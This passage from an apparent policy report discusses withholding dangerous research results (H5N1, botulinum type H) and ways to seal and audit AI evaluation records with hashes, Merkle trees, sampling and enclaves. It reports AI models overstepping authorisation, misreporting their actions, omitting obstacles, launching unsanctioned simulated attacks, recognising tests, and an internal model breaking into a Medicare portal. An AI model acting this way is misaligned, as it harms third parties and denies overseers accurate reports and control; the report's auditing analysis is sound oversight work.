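Scientists would choose a level before collecting data, and a local or regional committee would review the choice by a guaranteed deadline. A new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research, would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself. Researchers could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also cover private companies, which US policies tied to government grants often miss.

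At levels 3 and 4, researchers would send their code to a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data, and only results that passed a safety check could leave. IBBIS instead gives approved users the data itself, so each approval creates another copy. A secure environment would avoid this, and an AI developer could use one to let auditors examine a withheld attack or test result. It would be expensive, though, particularly if users needed enough computing power to train models. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a shared environment because small laboratories could not afford their own.

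The levels assume that data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour is especially important for teaching a model dangerous skills, an assumption that Bloomfield and colleagues say needs more testing. Some models already predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone, and if that approach works widely, the levels would have to change. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative considers it an open question whether controls should cover only data on human pathogens or a much broader range.

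An outbreak would severely test the system, as the title of the blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. But in the first weeks of an epidemic, when shared data may be most valuable, officials may still be arguing about whether the outbreak is significant. The restrictions could instead lift automatically once a health authority reports a set number of cases, and the board could restore them if the outbreak fades.

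## Bird flu and botulinum results withheld before AI

Microsoft's team was able to give its toxin data to IBBIS, an existing organization that was willing to hold it. Biologists who withheld dangerous results a decade earlier had no such organization. In 2011 the US government asked two groups of bird flu researchers not to publish their methods. It promised to pass the details to people who needed them, but nobody had worked out how. In 2013 a state laboratory in California announced a new botulinum toxin without publishing its gene sequence. Before the announcement, the laboratory had spent about two years putting off requests for the bacteria that made the toxin. Both sets of results are now public, so it is possible to see what the secrecy achieved and whether the claims of danger were right.

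### The promised channel for bird flu data

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. By January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them fatal, according to figures quoted in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. Some virologists thought the true death rate was much lower because mild cases went unrecorded. The virus did not spread easily between people, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so.

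Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each altered the bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier announced his result at a conference. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him describing the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

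US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review both manuscripts. The board had no legal authority over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* notes. It recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed and passed the recommendation on to the journals as a non-binding request.

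The second half of the plan was to share the withheld details through a restricted channel. In NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), dated 20 December, officials said the government was "working to establish a mechanism" to give the details securely to people with a legitimate need, meaning flu researchers and the laboratories that watch for dangerous changes in the virus. They didn't say who would judge requests, who would hold the full papers or what recipients would have to sign. Board member Michael Imperiale said in a report carried by WRVO Public Media (2012) that the government had led the board to understand "there would be a way" to share the details.

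The main legal obstacle was export control. Redaction was supposed to be acceptable because the details would still be shared with people who needed them, but many of those with the strongest need worked abroad, in countries where H5N1 was circulating. Export-control laws cover information as well as goods, although they generally exempt openly published science. CTV News reported that the laws apply when someone has to withhold information for security reasons, and that they would have made it impossible to share the data if the journals had printed redacted papers.

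Full publication ran into export law too, at least in the Netherlands. According to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*, the Dutch government used its own controls to stop Fouchier from sending his revised manuscript to *Science*. (CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota that runs a news service.)

Ken Berns, another board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for forwarding the details and "no agency was willing to take it on". The government could have classified the research, but that would have made it even harder to share with foreign laboratories.

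### Why the board changed its advice

In January 2012 the authors and other H5N1 researchers agreed to suspend the most worrying experiments for 60 days while scientists discussed what to do (NIH 2012). The authors presented further data at a World Health Organization meeting in February, after which 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The authors then revised their manuscripts.

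The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some clarifications. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority wrote that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought knowing the mutations could help laboratories recognise dangerous strains in nature, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation on flu.

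The six who voted against publishing Fouchier's work had read the same manuscripts and heard the same presentations. They concluded that his modified viruses spread through the air and appeared as lethal as the original strain. They thought the paper would enable misuse soon, while the benefits to surveillance would take longer because the existing system could not detect such a virus in time.

Berns said of the majority's decision that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work". CTV News also reported that one member said the board would have preferred to stand by its original advice. But Kawaoka told Scientific American that he thought the board had come to better understand the public health value of the work (*Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*).

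These accounts are compatible. The new evidence probably persuaded most members that the papers were less dangerous than they had thought, and the lack of a channel made redaction much less attractive. It is hard to say which mattered more. In March the board still urged the government to build a channel, because it expected other findings to need one soon.

Outsiders also can't tell how far the authors' revisions affected the vote. The board first advised on the manuscripts it had read in the autumn, then on the revised versions. If the authors had published hashes of the first manuscripts, they could release those manuscripts now, and readers could check them against the hashes and see how the descriptions of the danger had changed.

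In April 2012, NIH Director Francis Collins announced that he and the health secretary accepted the board's new advice (Collins 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The methods had stayed unpublished for four to six months after the December announcement.

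### A toxin without an antitoxin

Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxins in case someone uses it as a weapon. Before 2013, scientists recognised seven types, A to G. An antitoxin that neutralises one type does not neutralise the others, which is how scientists tell the types apart.

In October 2013 a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth type of botulinum toxin. Bacteria in a sample from a sick baby produced type B toxin and a second toxin, which the team named type H. They gave mice the toxin-producing strain with antitoxins for all seven known types, supplied by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and none neutralised the second toxin, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*.

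The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to put gene sequences in a public database. It made an exception because the authors feared that someone could use the sequence to make an untreatable toxin. David Hooper, the deputy editor, said the authors planned to release the sequence once somebody had developed an antitoxin, but he could not say when that would be.

Several people objected to publishing the discovery without the evidence. One of the journal's reviewers agreed that the sequence was too risky to release immediately but recommended waiting a year or two and then publishing everything. Fouchier told Scientific American much the same thing, and added that other laboratories would not recognise the strain from the information in the papers.

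The editors wrote that the authors had consulted several federal agencies and "received approval" to publish without the sequence. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, denied this on behalf of the Department of Health and Human Services, saying that officials had not seen the manuscripts, had no power to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence. The California department had also told reporters that the agencies wanted secrecy, but later retracted this. Hooper said the secrecy had been Arnon's idea. Google's vague statement that it contacted the government about its quantum circuits could easily be misread in the same way.

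### Two years of requests

Arnon's laboratory controlled access to both the sequence and the bacteria. The CDC first asked for the bacteria in 2011, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014). On 29 May 2012 Arnon met officials from the CDC, the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Defense and the FBI. Leonard Smith of the US Army's infectious disease institute recalled that everybody from the government asked for the strain, to test stockpiled treatments against it. In September an NIH official, Michael Kurilla, wrote to Arnon that if all he could expect was more letters, he would "simply declare defeat". The CDC received the strain in January 2014.

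Other botulinum specialists had no more success. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for the sequence several times, and Arnon suggested that he search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel doubted that the sequence alone would be enough to make a good weapon, because the toxin on its own would lack the proteins that normally stabilise it. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years, wrote to the journal that nobody could judge whether the toxin was new without access to the material. The editors replied that they had expected the authors to share the material with reputable scientists.

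Arnon seems to have been sincerely worried. His friend Smith said Arnon did not want to release information that could later harm the United States. But Arnon told the editors that anyone could request the sequence under California's Public Records Act. He encouraged them to write an editorial supporting his decision, partly because it would help in any legal dispute. He also feared hackers, so his team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off computer hard drives. NPR learned about the officials' frustration from emails it obtained under the same Act. A public body that wants to be a custodian should therefore find out in advance what the law lets it keep secret.

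California eventually transferred control of the strain to the federal government, which let government-vetted researchers obtain it under the existing rules for dangerous microbes and toxins. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sequenced the strain themselves and published the result on 11 December 2014 in *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060, Encoding Botulinum Neurotoxin* (Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues, 2014). Rummel was a co-author.

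| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The CDC first asks for the strain |
| 29 May 2012 | Federal officials meet Arnon and ask again |
| October 2013 | The California team announces type H without the sequence |
| January 2014 | The CDC receives the strain |
| December 2014 | FDA scientists publish the genome |
| June 2015 | The CDC and the University of Wisconsin publish their antitoxin tests |
| August 2021 | The California team publishes a complete genome |

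### What the antitoxin tests found

The FDA released the genome before anyone had published evidence that an antitoxin worked, but its scientists knew about early CDC results showing that type A antitoxin neutralised the toxin. Robert Tauxe of the CDC explained why in a report carried by Connecticut Public (2014). He said the part of the toxin that cuts a protein in the nerve cell resembles type F, but the larger part, which the immune system mostly recognises, is very similar to type A.

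Maslanka, Luquez and colleagues (2015) published the full results in *A Novel Botulinum Neurotoxin, Previously Reported as Serotype H, Has a Hybrid-Like Structure*. They tested the toxin in mice and nerve cells and found that existing type A antitoxins completely eliminated its effects. One of these antitoxins was part of the product that American doctors already used to treat botulism. By the usual definition, a toxin that type A antitoxin neutralises is not a new type.

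Maslanka told CIDRAP that the California team might have got a different result because it used an older military antitoxin that had lost potency. She called this a guess, and it does not explain why separate CDC antitoxins also failed in California. Another possibility is that neutralising the toxin takes an unusually large dose of antitoxin.

Later work supports this second explanation. In *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060 Is Immunologically Equivalent to BoNT/HA* (2019), Fan, Barash and colleagues, including Arnon, accepted that type A antitoxin works. But they reported that neutralising this toxin took 500 times as much of the standard treatment as neutralising ordinary type A toxin, so one vial might not be enough for some patients. The review *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* gives a range of 20 to more than 500 times, depending on the antitoxin.

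The original warning was therefore overstated but had some basis. Doctors had a treatment all along, although it was much weaker against this toxin than against the familiar ones. Scientists have continued to disagree about the toxin's name after the dispute over its danger ended. Some call it FA and others HA. The discoverers still called it type H when they released their own complete genome in 2021 (Dover, Barash and colleagues, *Closed Genome Sequence of Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060 Type Bh*).

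### Testing a claim before announcing it

The CDC needed at most eleven months with the strain to reach the early finding that reassured the FDA. At that pace, if Arnon had handed over the strain just after the May 2012 meeting, the CDC could have had the result by the end of April 2013, before his team submitted its papers in May. The team could then have reported an unusual toxin that the existing treatment neutralised, which would have removed the main argument for hiding the sequence.

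The condition for releasing the sequence was also badly chosen. The researchers were waiting for an antitoxin, but an effective one already existed. Nobody could discover this without testing the toxin, and withholding the strain prevented those tests. A developer that promises to reveal an attack "once a defence exists" could create the same problem if it doesn't let anyone try the existing defences.

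To test whether antitoxins worked, a laboratory needed the bacteria or the sequence from which to make the toxin, so a hash of the sequence would not have exposed the mistake. An attacker would want the same materials, so the testers have to be few and carefully chosen. Similarly, if an AI developer withholds a model because of what it can do, outside experts need to run the model as well as read the developer's report.

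Two cases cannot show how often claims of danger are exaggerated. People remember these two partly because the secrecy caused a public dispute, and a result that proved as bad as its discoverers feared might still be secret. Other researchers confirmed Google's claim about its quantum circuits by matching them. Bird flu is weaker evidence of exaggeration than botulinum, because a third of the board still thought Fouchier's paper dangerous after a full review.

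Setting up a restricted channel in advance has better support. The lack of one was an obstacle in 2012, and in a 2013 editorial about the toxin, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman complained that scientists were still "inadequately served by just two options", full release and classification. Paul Keim, who wrote a commentary on the 2015 tests, argued that California could have shared the sequence confidentially under laboratories' existing agreements for exchanging materials. Relman, Keim and Berns all served on the NSABB, though, so their views are not fully independent.

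A channel is also of little use if the holder can refuse to use it. The strain did not leave California for more than two years, despite the federal rules that eventually governed its distribution, because the officials who wanted it apparently could only request it. Keim suggested giving sensitive data to a third party with no stake in the research, or adding a sunset clause that would eventually force its release. The third party would have helped more in this case, provided that it received the strain as well as the sequence and could send both to the CDC without Arnon's permission.

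## Registering a capability evaluation: the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The argument over the botulinum toxin ended after other laboratories got the strain and tested it. OpenAI has reported a worrying result about GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders cannot get the model to test it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved it because it fell below the company's safety standards in internal tests.

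Most of what is public comes from one *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, which Reuters and other outlets relayed. Jain said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it misreported its own actions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it sometimes continued without asking permission, and used outside tools even when that could be unsafe. It was also better at finishing difficult tasks. Jain said it was hard to make a model persist through obstacles and still stay within its limits.

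Strictly speaking, these tests measured what the model tends to do, while a capability evaluation measures what it can do. The same kind of record would suit both. It is unclear how much of this finding is hazardous. OpenAI could probably publish the scores safely, but the transcripts might show how an AI agent gets around its restrictions.

OpenAI publishes test results in a system card when it releases a model, so this practice does not cover a shelved model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the main findings of the successor's system card, which compare it with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when it reported its work.

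That sounds a lot like one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. The shelved model may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have relaxed its standard in the seven weeks between the two decisions, and outsiders can't tell which. Jain said GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out that the *Journal* did not say which two. The news reports also don't give the scores, the number of tasks or the pass mark.

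The tests of GPT-6 Astra show why those details matter. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* called it better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and described a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In simulated cybersecurity scenarios run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), however, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack on a software supplier in 29.2 percent of runs, against 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Both results can be right, because AISI used different tasks and tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards.

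### A record OpenAI could have sealed

This record is an illustration with invented details, and OpenAI has not said that it keeps anything like it. The lab would seal a plan before the test and a file of results afterwards, each with a nonce and an independent timestamp.

| Sealed before the run | What it might contain for GPT-6.1 Astra | False claim it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Question tested | Does the model exceed the permissions a user gave it? | "We were testing something else" |
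| Task set | Every task, with the permissions granted in each | "The tasks it failed were never part of the test" |
| Scoring rule | What counts as overstepping or a false report, and who decides | "Borderline cases were always going to count as passes" |
| Danger threshold | The failure rate at which OpenAI would not release the model | "This result was always acceptable" |
| Effort allowed | Attempts per task, time, tools, prompts and any extra training | "We tried hard and it couldn't do it" |

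| Sealed after the run | What it might contain for GPT-6.1 Astra | False claim it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Weight hash | A hash of the tested model's weights | "That was a different version" |
| System settings | Hidden instructions, available tools, which safeguards were on | "It failed only because we had switched the safeguards off" |
| Full transcripts | Every prompt, answer and action | "It asked for permission first" |
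| Scores | The result of each run, and the totals | "The failure rate was much lower" |
| Graders' notes | Reasons for each score, and disagreements | "Nobody doubted the scoring" |
| Dated plain-language description | A page on what the lab thought the result meant | "We didn't realise it was serious" |

A sealed record exposes such a claim only when somebody opens it, and only if the lab filled it in honestly.

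Government testers already ask for much of this information. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED) for an international network of AI testing bodies, says evaluators should at least state a test's purpose, method, model settings, limitations and conflicts of interest. It advises them to withhold dangerous material and to describe in general terms how they made it. Sealing a plan adds evidence of what the lab decided before it saw the results.

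The plan needs to say whether the threshold applies to the measured score or to the bottom of its confidence interval, because otherwise the lab can choose after seeing both. ISED gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions. The 95 percent confidence interval, which accounts for chance in the selection of questions, runs from 74 to 89 percent. Suppose those questions were tasks in which Astra had to stay within its permissions, and OpenAI required a score of at least 80 percent. The measured score would pass, but the bottom of the interval would not.

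A lab that gives a model one attempt and no tools may miss an ability that a determined user could bring out, while a lab that tries thousands of prompts may find a failure that ordinary users would never meet. The tasks can also provoke the behaviour being tested. According to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests*, AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs with OpenAI and Anthropic agents, and judged that some of the tasks were difficult or impossible as set up. Some agents that got stuck then looked for a way around the limits. An auditor with the full task set could check whether the shelved model took unauthorised actions only on difficult or impossible tasks or on ordinary work too.

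A timestamp on the plan does not prove that the lab wrote the plan before testing the model. The lab could run the test in private, write a plan to suit the result, seal it, and then hold an official run. To make this harder, an outside evaluator could supply some of the tasks after the plan is timestamped, so that the lab can't have rehearsed them. The plan should also list every evaluation the lab intends to run on the model. OpenAI has mentioned two evaluations in which GPT-6.1 did worse, and it presumably ran many others.

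### What a weight hash fixes

A model's weights are billions of numbers stored in one or more files. Hashing a single file commits the lab to every number in it. If there are several files, the lab can hash each one and then hash the list of hashes. The weights need no nonce because nobody could guess them. If the hash is in the record and an auditor can still compare it with the files, OpenAI could not claim in 2028 that the bad results came from an abandoned early draft.

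The hash identifies a specific file of model weights, not the model more broadly. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, changes the weights and therefore the hash. Compression also changes the hash because it stores each weight less precisely. Saving the same weights in a different format produces a new hash too.

This strictness is useful because small changes to a model can affect how it performs. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), an experiment on verifiable testing, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran a small open model, Llama 3.1, with and without compression. The compressed version answered 51.4 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly and the full version 58.9 percent, although the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. A safety result for the full version might not hold for the compressed one.

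Comparing two models' hashes does not reveal how much the models differ. Changing one number out of a trillion produces an unrelated hash, and so does retraining from scratch. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI planned to look for the cause of GPT-6.1's problems and keep refining the underlying model. The refined model would have a new hash whether or not OpenAI succeeded, so comparing hashes would not show whether GPT-6.2 is a repaired GPT-6.1 or still has the same fault. OpenAI would have to describe how it produced the new model from the old one, and auditors would have to repeat the tests.

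A weight hash also does not show that the hashed file produced the transcripts. A lab could hash one model and test another, through fraud or a filing mistake. An auditor with access to the file can run the tasks again, but the answers won't match word for word, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Schnabl and colleagues ran the compressed Llama model in three setups and got scores of 51.4, 52.6 and 48.6 percent, a spread they attribute to this randomness. The auditor therefore has to compare rates. If Astra oversteps in 20 percent of the sealed transcripts but in 2 percent of the new runs, the file is probably the wrong one or the settings have changed.

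None of this is possible if the weights no longer exist or if nobody outside the lab may run them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated an unnamed, unreleased model that played a key role in the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Deactivating a model need not mean deleting it, but if OpenAI did delete the weights, nobody could check them against a hash. When a lab seals a record, it should therefore also promise to keep the weights for a stated number of years and set terms on which an auditor may run them. The lab would have to guard the weights for all that time, which is a real burden if the model is as dangerous as recorded.

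### Opening some transcripts and not others

If OpenAI hashed all its transcripts as one document, an auditor who wanted to check a few harmless ones would have to receive the dangerous ones too. Hashing each transcript separately would solve this, but the lab would have to publish thousands of hashes.

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, needs only one published value. Suppose there are eight transcripts. The lab adds a different nonce to each and hashes it, which gives h1 to h8. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so that h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4), and so on. The four results become two in the same way, and the last two become one, called the root:

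root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678).

The lab publishes the root. To open transcript 3 later, it hands over the transcript, its nonce and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes transcript 3 to get h3, combines that with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the published root, transcript 3 was in the sealed set. The auditor sees only hashes of the other seven transcripts.

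Doubling the number of transcripts adds only one hash to each opening. If each of the 54,000 tasks in OpenAI's Codex simulation had its own transcript, the tree would have 16 levels above the transcripts, so an opening would need 16 extra hashes, which take up 512 bytes with SHA3-256.

Without the separate nonces, an auditor who knew the fourth task could use h4 to check whether the model had refused it with a stock sentence.

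A tree proves that a transcript was included, but a lab can leave transcripts out before it computes the root. If the sealed plan specifies 500 tasks with four attempts each, there should be 2,000 transcripts, each labelled with its task and attempt number, and the lab must produce whichever one the auditor names. An auditor who asks for the third attempt at task 117 will find out if it is missing, but can't tell whether the lab made that attempt five times and kept the transcript it liked.

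The lab may also want to open a transcript with a few dangerous lines removed. It can do this by making each passage a separate entry in the tree, but the auditor then has to trust that the missing lines were dangerous. Lawyers face a similar problem when one side must hand over documents but may redact, for example, medical information. Golle, Chow and Staddon (2008), in *Testable commitments*, devised a cryptographic check that a party has withheld only what it should, with no trusted third party. It is hard to see how to apply this to an attack transcript, because deciding whether a line is dangerous usually takes an expert, so someone with clearance to see the full transcript would have to review the cuts.

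### How many transcripts an auditor should check

An auditor can learn a good deal from a small random sample. Call a transcript faulty if the lab altered it or gave it a score that the scoring rule does not support. If a fraction f of a large set is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n transcripts includes at least one faulty one is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 5 percent of the items are faulty, the chance that a random sample of 60 includes at least one faulty item is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. The size of the full set hardly affects this chance, provided it is much larger than the sample.

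| Faulty transcripts | Chance that a sample of 60 includes one | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 95 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 45 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 6 percent | 2,995 |

If the auditor finds no faults in the 60 transcripts, they can be fairly confident that fewer than about 5 percent of the full set are faulty. In a set of 2,000, that could still be nearly 100 transcripts.

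The auditor also has to recognise a faulty transcript. If 5 percent of transcripts are faulty, an auditor who notices only half of the faulty ones has a 78 percent chance of catching one, rather than 95 percent. Someone who doesn't know the software involved could easily miss a subtle edit to the record of what an agent did.

Random samples are worst at catching fraud that involves only a few transcripts, which might be the kind that matters most, because a claim of danger can depend on a handful of runs in which the model did something alarming. If a lab faked three transcripts out of 1,000, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them only 17 percent of the time. The auditor should therefore read every transcript that the headline claim relies on and sample randomly from the rest. When the lab says a model is safe, the auditor should also read the runs that came closest to failing.

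The lab must not choose the sample, because it could pick 60 clean transcripts from a set in which half were faulty. It also must not be able to predict the sample before it publishes the root, or it could put the faulty transcripts in positions that won't be sampled. The auditor could choose, but a lab might then complain that the auditor had sought out embarrassing cases. A fairer method is to compute the sample from a public random number, such as the result of a lottery draw held after the root is timestamped. Both sides would agree in advance on how to turn the number into a list of transcripts.

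The lab may say that a selected transcript is too dangerous to open. If the lab can then substitute another, it controls the sample. The auditor should count a refusal as a fault unless a cleared reviewer can see the transcript instead.

### Hashing answers to dangerous questions

A sealed record keeps the test questions and answers from everyone but the auditor, so other developers can't use the same test on their own models. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions openly and the answers only as hashes. A developer can then put a question to its model, hash the model's answer and check whether it matches the published hash.

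In Bricman's scheme, several experts write questions. Each expert sends the auditor their questions with hashed answers, and the auditor passes the questions to the other experts, who answer the ones they can and send back hashes of their answers. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or for which the hashes didn't match, and publishes the rest. This lets the auditor check that the experts agree without reading their answers.

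An attacker could find an answer by hashing guesses until one matches. A secret nonce would prevent this, but it would also stop developers from checking their own answers. Bricman instead adds the question to the answer before hashing. Since the question is public, this only prevents an attacker from preparing one table of hashes that works for every question. His main defence is a deliberately slow hash function, which he says can take about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor.

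If each guess takes a minute and the answer is one of 10,000 common chemicals, one core can try them all in a week, and a thousand cores can do it in ten minutes. An attacker can also try a language model's best guesses first. If the right answer is among the first 100, one core will find it in under two hours.

Bricman accepts this. He argues that the scheme only has to make guessing more trouble than it is worth, and that a model able to narrow the answer down to 100 candidates already has some of the knowledge. But people who rely on an unreliable model often can't tell its good guesses from its bad ones, and the published hash lets them do so. The scheme is safer when the answer is obscure, and it needs an answer with only one correct form, because changing a single letter gives a different hash. It would not work for the Astra tests, in which a model could overstep its permissions in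 many different ways.

The questions may be dangerous too. Bricman worries that publishing them would draw attention to promising subjects, and he cites a report of militants who took up biological weapons only after their enemies repeatedly said such weapons were easy to make. A detailed question can also give away part of the answer. For example, a question about the fourth step of a procedure reveals that the step exists and what it involves.

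Bricman suggests hiding the sensitive questions among many harmless ones, which makes the score harder to interpret. If a tenth of the questions are dangerous, one model could score 90 percent while getting all of those wrong, and another could score 10 percent by answering only those correctly. These are extreme cases, as he says, but they mean a low score is weak evidence of safety. For the most sensitive subjects, it seems better to keep the questions sealed and bring the model to them for testing.

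Hashmarks also does not stop a developer from lying about its score. Bricman acknowledges this, and hoped that zero-knowledge proofs might one day prevent it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *P4Bench*, have since applied such proofs to private mathematics tests, so that the public need not trust the organiser to run the test and report the scores honestly. The method is far from routine for large models, and Schnabl and colleagues say that proving a model's computations this way is orders of magnitude slower than their own approach, which uses special hardware.

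### Attested evaluations

The hardware is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a closed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what is running inside. The chip can sign a statement of which software the enclave has loaded, using a key that nobody can extract from the chip. This statement, called an attestation, can link a weight hash to the results of a test.

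In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the developer and the auditor first check the enclave's attestation. The developer then sends in the encrypted model and the auditor the encrypted test, and neither sees the other's material. The enclave hashes both, runs the test, and signs a statement linking the score to the two hashes. The statement goes into a public log. Later, a user who talks to a model in another enclave can check that it is the same file that was tested.

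The protocol also covers compression. An enclave can compress the full model and sign a statement that gives the hashes of both versions. This shows outsiders that one file is a compressed copy of the other, but not that the two behave alike, so a score for the copy is only indirect evidence about the original.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype handled about 1.8 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. They report that it cost 21.7 times as much as a graphics chip, but in their own price list that figure is for an ordinary processor with no enclave. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on the graphics chip, or about 48 times as much. They expect a version that runs on secure graphics chips to cost perhaps five times the normal price. At the time, that hardware could not spread one enclave across several graphics chips,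 which ruled out the largest models.

In August 2026, Google tried the idea on a commercial model, in tests that hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from the testers (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software coordinating the tests, identifies the testers in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. They were AVERI, which used unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute, which used its own. Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute had tried the same software in 2024, but with public questions and a small public model, GPT-2, so neither had anything confidential to protect.

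The pilot is an advance on the 2025 prototype because it ran on graphics chips with material that both sides wanted to protect. But the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model from an earlier generation. Google also mainly wanted to show that the model could not have seen the questions in advance, whereas a registrar sealing a record needs proof of which file produced which result.

People who rely on an attestation have to trust the company that made the secure hardware. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on hardware from several makers so that readers can choose which to believe. This makes a result harder to fake, but it also makes the model or the questions easier to steal, because a thief would need to break into only one of the enclaves.

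An attested test of GPT-6.1 Astra would have been harder than either of these experiments because OpenAI was testing an agent that uses tools over long tasks. A list of questions fits easily in an enclave, but this test would also have needed simulated websites, files and accounts inside it. If OpenAI could build that, the enclave could put the transcripts into a hash tree and sign the root together with the weight hash. An auditor who later opened 60 transcripts would know that the registered weights had produced them. OpenAI could still repeat an attempt until it came out well, unless the enclave's program counted every run.

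Even a perfect attestation would only show how the model behaved during the test. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, that the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. AISI likewise warned that awareness of the simulation might have affected its own results. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, a genuine attestation would certify a misleading score. The full transcripts are the best place to look for this, since they sometimes include the model's remarks about being tested, but a model can notice the test and write nothing about it.

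## Regulators and safety institutes as registrars

A lab can hash its own test records, but somebody outside the lab has to receive the hashes, date them and notice if the lab doesn't reveal a record as promised. Government bodies are obvious candidates because several already collect reports from AI developers. Australia had nobody in this role in 2026, when its government and OpenAI disputed how long the company had known about a break-in.

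### What OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's account of what followed. The model had trouble finding the figures and discovered a way into the non-public side of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says the model did not access individual patients' records.

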